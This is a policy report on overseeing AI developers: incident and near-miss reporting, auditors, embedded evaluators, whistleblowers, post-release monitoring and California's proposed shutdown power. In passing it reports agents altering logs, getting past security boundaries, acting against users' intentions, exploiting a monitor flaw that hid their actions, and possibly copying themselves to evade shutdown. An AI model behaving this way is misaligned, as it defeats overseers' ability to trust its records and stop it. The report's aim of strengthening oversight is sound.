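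Older industries have faced many of these problems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) covers reporting in nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have official or industry systems as well as independent databases.

Some of their evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. In research they cite, laws requiring American companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report cases in which thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by about 13%. The AI Act's exemption for testing could create a similar loophole, since a company can describe much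 of what it does with a new model as testing.

Wei and Heim also warn that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. People describe their mistakes more freely when nobody will punish them, but a forum that cannot impose consequences does not hold anyone to account in Bovens's sense. Industries therefore often run a separate system for each purpose. US airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, while pilots and other staff can send confidential reports of smaller problems to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA's system has received over two million reports since 1975.

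### Near misses, overload and self-incrimination

The argument for reporting near misses is that they are far more common than harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. A regulator that waits for harm has very few cases to learn from, and in AI one of them could be a catastrophe.

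Near-miss reporting might have given an early warning of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had reported May's irregular activity within 15 days, a regulator would have known about it by mid-June, almost four weeks before the break-in. The regulator might not have understood the warning, since OpenAI itself did not, but it could have asked other developers whether they had seen anything similar. Anthropic might then have found its own breaches earlier.

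By the same arithmetic, reports could overload the people who have to read them. Suppose that AI agents cause 20 harmful incidents a year and 300 near misses for each one. If every near miss is reported, that makes 6,000 near-miss reports a year. At two working days each, reading them properly would take 12,000 working days. The EU unit responsible for enforcement had 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. At 220 working days each, they have 7,920 days a year for all their work.

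A regulator could reduce the load by asking for full reports only when an agent gets past a security boundary or tampers with its own records, and for monthly totals of all other incidents. Those totals would need a fixed definition of a minor incident, or they would be no more comparable from year to year than newspaper coverage. The AI companies already have such cases to count. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These are examples and do not give a rate, because the figure does not include how many tasks the agents had performed.

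Self-incrimination is harder to solve. A company that reports a near miss gives plaintiffs and prosecutors evidence that it knew of a danger, which they could use if the danger later caused harm. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Wei and Heim also warn that firms afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records, which would leave investigators worse off than if there had been no duty to report.

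To protect people who report, NASA removes their names, and in most cases the aviation regulator cannot use their reports to punish them. Anonymity would be difficult to provide in AI because so few companies train the most capable models. Even with the names removed, most readers could guess which developer had 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board. The aviation model has also failed on American railways, where only 23 of 800 companies joined a similar system, also run by NASA.

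A safe harbour would have to protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes. A court could refuse to admit a company's near-miss report as evidence but still admit the underlying logs, and the company could lose the protection if it reported late or left out something important. Companies would still have a reason to report, because they could be penalised for not doing so. Victims would lose little, since many of these reports would probably never exist without the safe harbour. The case for protection is much weaker when an event has already damaged someone else's systems, and mandatory reporting with penalties for failing to file seems more appropriate for those events.

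### Harm without an event

Better rules could have brought all four cases in the first table to a regulator's attention sooner. Each had a date, a place and a responsible company, even when nobody knew these details at the time. A teenager's growing reliance on a chatbot has no single date, and neither does the loss of junior jobs across thousands of firms. Lowering the reporting threshold does not help with such gradual harms, because there is still no moment when anyone would know to file a report.

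Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the EU's guidance to cover cumulative harm explicitly. That would help with a series of identifiable events, such as small failures that spread through a power grid. It would help much less with slow changes in what people believe or can do on their own. Even if a legislature made such changes reportable, companies would still need a way to notice them.

Medicine has had the same difficulty with drugs that make a common illness slightly more common. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a randomised trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. American doctors could have reported side effects throughout the five years it had been on sale. But many patients who take painkillers are old enough to have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug.

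A regulator could make a slow harm reportable by tying the reporting duty to a measurement. If a chatbot company regularly surveyed its users about reliance, the regulator could require it to report any rise of more than two percentage points in the share who struggled to manage without the chatbot. The company would then have a definite finding to report and a deadline for reporting it. But it would first have to run the survey, and none of the three reporting duties requires one.

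## Auditors, embedded evaluators and public monitoring bodies

A company that surveyed its own users about reliance could choose questions that made the problem look rare, so somebody else would have to check. An auditor could visit once a year to see whether the company follows its rules. Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work at a developer with roughly an employee's access, could examine models while the company is still building them. A public body could collect data on how people use AI and what happens to them afterwards. By late 2026, governments, companies and researchers had proposed or started versions of all three.

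| Arrangement | What it sees | Who pays | What it can detect | What triggers action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's auditor laws | The controls a company chooses to have audited | The company | Breaches of state law or the company's own standards | Nothing automatic | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Evidence of compliance | The developer | Breaches of the rules audited | The yearly audit date | A published summary |
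| METR's team at Anthropic | Internal tools, staff and most records | METR takes no fee but gets free use of models | Weak safeguards and risky conduct before release | METR's decision to publish | Publicity |
| California's proposals of November 2026 | Whatever evaluators need, with findings passed to the state | Developers | Breaches of state standards, loss of control | Failure to prove compliance, or imminent catastrophe | Court limits on development, or a shutdown |
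| Monitoring after release | Company data joined with public statistics | Mainly governments | Slow and widely spread effects | Not yet defined | Warnings, new safeguards or new rules |

### Registered auditors and compulsory audits

In September 2026 California became the first US state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 only registered auditors may check whether an AI company's internal controls meet state law. Mondaq reports that these auditors cannot have a financial interest likely to impair their objectivity or review their own earlier work. They also cannot assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for the work being audited. A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show the state that they can assess AI risks and must report their relevant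 funding sources every year.

Neither law requires a company to commission an audit, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Nobody yet knows how much weight a court would give it. Companies that expect a bad report can decline to be audited, so those that volunteer may be the ones that expect a good report.

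On 18 September Governor Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked a group of experts whether California should go further, for instance by placing evaluators inside AI companies. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's law on the most capable models, would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

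MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July, applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, they must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries.

The White House accord of September 2026 addresses some of the same issues but relies only on promises. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No common standard governs how evaluators work with companies or what their reports must include. A company could therefore keep its pledge to work with an evaluator by giving one a few days with a finished model.

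SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five working days but had only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators given more time with a finished model would still miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things outside the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers all its agents. Apollo does this kind of work and wants to do more of it, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the attack supports its case, since the model mainly responsible was a prototype that OpenAI had never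 released.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. In mid-September, it announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access.

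Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes the access Anthropic has given the NGO METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

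Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, while METR can only publish. And when METR reported in November on how fast Anthropic was improving its models, the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

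OpenAI began with a smaller trial, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Two people found this in three weeks, which is good evidence that access to a company's internal systems reveals things that testing a finished model does not. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and they could not themselves disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

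In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which sets a lower standard than Altman's promise.

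### The client chooses the auditor

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

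A company that shops for a favourable audit can do damage even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If someone outside the company picks one auditor at random, the fault gets through 20% of the time. If the company can consult all five and publish only the most favourable report, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, the fault gets through 67% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one auditor misses it.

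METR does not charge AI companies for its work, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But it has disclosed that free computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

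Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed. The experts Newsom convened suggest that California consider assigning auditors itself. Assignment would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a common fund would keep auditors from losing income over a harsh report. Neither measure would increase the number of qualified people. NPR's sources count only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and specialists who understand these models have usually worked with the companies that make them.

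Even an honest and well-paid auditor may check the wrong thing. A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its rules, and developers largely write their own. Suppose a company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, but the test is too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. The auditor would confirm that the company ran the test and report no problem. Europe's platform audits have a similar weakness. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law.

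Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a better design, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims. If a developer claims that its monitor covers everything its agents do, the evaluator looks for a way around the monitor, much as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. It also helps to keep the tests secret from the developer. MINT Lab describes a pilot evaluation at Google, run with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in which the company could not see the evaluator's test questions and so could not prepare its model for them.

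Testing developers' claims works only for risks they have made claims about. Apollo's design covers the risk that models covertly work against their developers. If a chatbot company has never claimed that its product makes users less lonely, or that it doesn't make them more dependent, an evaluator has no claim about those effects to refute.

### Protection for insiders

Auditors depend partly on what a company shows them, but its staff may know what it left out. The case against Meta relied heavily on such insiders. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies, but late amendments limited this protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts covered any employee, contractor or board member, and that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry.

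Legal protection is also limited, mostly to reports of injuries or deaths that have already happened, a predicted catastrophe, or a breach of the law. By contrast, federal laws for aviation and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard. On the newspaper's reading of SB 53, the law would not have protected a contractor who noticed in early 2026 that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running.

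Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, defends a narrower scope because broad protection could expose trade secrets and some people might abuse it. That is a fair reason to restrict whom people may tell, but a weaker one to restrict who may speak, since a regulator could receive reports in confidence. Newsom's experts recommend extending the protection to contractors and former employees. People may also stay silent for fear of losing money. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told the US Senate in 2024 that departing staff would have lost all their shares in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. SB 53 does not address such agreements.

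### Disclosure as a source of evidence

California's approach follows a theory that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain it as a response to the evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. Because companies know most about their models, SB 53 lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then check what the companies say. Legislators can later use what the disclosures and checks reveal to write more specific rules, so a government can act early without guessing which precautions work.

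The results depend on details that California is still settling. If companies can describe their precautions vaguely, nobody can test whether they followed them. If the state has no good way to sort incident reports, the serious ones may sit unread. Singer and colleagues find that California also needs to:

- strengthen the organisations that evaluate and assess models;
- make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government;
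- prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

The lack of compulsory audits is the most damaging of these gaps, because the theory needs both trust and checking. SB 53 lost its audit requirement before it passed. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that without outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in egregious cases. For now, California has to rely mostly on what companies choose to measure.

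The Carnegie report also shows how small the field is. One member of its writing group now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and an advisory group member works at OpenAI. The report discloses all three affiliations, and they do not discredit it, but a state that wanted experts without such ties would have few to choose from.

### Three kinds of data from after release

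Auditors and embedded evaluators examine developers, but the effects on users, patients and workers occur elsewhere. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should collect and connect information on where organisations have built AI models into their work, how people use the resulting applications, and what effects follow.

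| Information | Who holds it | What is available today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where models are integrated | The companies that run models on their servers | Surveys such as the US Census Bureau's | Which services depend on which model |
| How people use them | The companies that provide the applications | Usage reports by firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Common definitions, outside checks, use across several products |
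| What effects follow | Hospitals, employers, schools, statistics offices | Incident databases, employment and health records | A link to people's AI use |

Connecting records held by different organisations can reveal harms that each might miss alone. Suppose that a model update on 3 March makes a hospital application underrate chest pain. The company running the model knows which applications switched to the new version, the application's provider knows which hospitals used it to decide which patients to see first, and the hospitals know which patients had heart attacks. Someone with all three sets of data could compare hospitals that switched on 3 March with those that switched in April, which would provide the comparison group that most studies of AI lack.

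Nobody routinely connects such data for AI. When Stein and colleagues wrote their paper, public institutes in Britain and the United States had voluntary agreements to test leading models before release. The paper suggested extending these agreements to data from after release. Companies' usage reports are useful, but each company chooses its own categories and can change them, as OpenAI warned it might with its counts of distressed users.

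Governments already collect comparable data in other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by requesting simple totals, such as how much each industry and region uses a model, how often the model is unavailable, and what people ask it to do. If use by power companies jumped, for example, a regulator could check those companies for over-reliance before anything failed.

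Companies may object that the totals would show competitors where to find customers. Privacy is a more serious objection to detailed usage data. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) warns that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. Totals by industry avoid most of that danger, but they cannot show whether a teenager is becoming dependent on a chatbot. To find that out, a public body would have to survey the same volunteers repeatedly and ask their permission to use their chatbot records. This approach would also cover people who use several chatbots, but open-weight models would remain hard to track.

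Stein and colleagues cite evidence that industry-funded monitoring can be poor. They also warn that governments can end up protecting business at the expense of safety if they promise companies full confidentiality.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that a monitoring body with good data reviews a developer's systems every week, and that a real danger is present in 1% of weeks. Its alarm goes off in 90% of the dangerous weeks and in 5% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, it can expect these results:

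| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No danger | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 58.5 alarms, about 15%, are real. The alarm is fairly accurate, but safe weeks are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. Catching every real danger would raise the share of real alarms only to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

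The body would get about three alarms a year, and there is a 43% chance that the first five would all be false. After nearly two years of nothing but false alarms, the people who receive them might well have stopped taking them seriously.

The 15% also depends on how often real danger is present, which nobody knows for new risks. If danger were present in one week in a thousand, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. If it were present in one week in ten, 67% would be. Two experts could therefore agree about how well the alarm works and still disagree about whether to act when it goes off.

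A 15% chance of danger can still justify action. If stopping a system for a week costs $50 million and would prevent the harm, stopping makes sense once the harm would exceed about $325 million. Cheaper responses make sense for much smaller harms. After any alarm, a company could save its logs, tell the regulator and run a different test. If that test were as accurate as the alarm and made its mistakes independently, about 77% of the cases that both flagged would be real. But requiring both to flag a danger would miss almost two real dangers in ten, instead of one with the alarm alone. A second test that read the same logs would also tend to repeat the alarm's mistakes, particularly if agents had altered those logs, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

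The company has an incentive to say that an alarm is false, and it will be right 85% of the time. Agreeing on the response before anyone knows whose product is involved or what stopping it would cost therefore helps. A usable threshold specifies what is measured, how it is measured, what level triggers action, what the action is and who must take it. For example, if more than 1 in 10,000 agent runs gets past a security boundary in a week, the head of security must stop such runs within a day and keep them stopped until an outside evaluator has found the cause.

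Setting a threshold in advance achieves little if the company can move it. Anthropic narrowed its definition of dangerous help with new weapons as its models came closer to meeting it. A regulator could let a company tighten a threshold at any time but make it wait a year before loosening one. A fixed threshold can also be wrong, as happened with rules based on computing power, so someone has to review it regularly, preferably when no warning is active.

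### California's proposed power to stop a model

On 18 November Newsom released the recommendations he had ordered in September. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set minimum standards for AI developers instead of letting companies set their own. Licensed evaluators would test models throughout training, development and use. They would give the state their findings without redactions, which would remove the main weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, at least for the government.

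Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that companies would have to prove that they comply. If a company could not, a court could stop it from developing its models further until it did. The burden of proof matters a great deal for risks that are hard to quantify, because whoever has to prove something uncertain will often fail. California's plan would put that burden on the developer, whereas in the chatbot lawsuits it falls mainly on the families. A safe model might be held up because nobody knows how to prove it is safe. Standards that require specific evidence, such as a successful shutdown test, would reduce that problem.

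In an emergency, the developer would have the first chance to act. If it did not, state officials could order the model shut down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

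An alarm with a 15% chance of being real would probably not count as compelling evidence, so use of the power would depend on how quickly evaluators could check further. A temporary order that can be challenged does less harm if it is mistaken, which is a reason not to require near-certainty before issuing one.

A legal order to stop a model has no effect unless someone can carry it out, so companies would have to test their shutdown plans and have an independent evaluator check them. They would also have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model copying itself elsewhere or an intruder gaining access to the controls. No such plan could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

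Dependence on a model could also weaken officials' power to stop it. If thousands of hospitals and benefit offices used the model, officials might hesitate to shut it down even with strong evidence of danger, because doing so would cause immediate harm. Data on where the model was integrated would let them identify who depended on it before switching it off. They could then cut off its autonomous agents first and keep it running in hospitals, or warn each office to call in staff who can work without it.

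The plan would also let the state cap how much computing power companies devote to automated AI research. Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, welcomed the plan's standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown power but did not mention the cap. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted bills by late November and wanted them passed before he left office. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. If they passed it by a simple majority in a special session, it would take effect about three months after the session.
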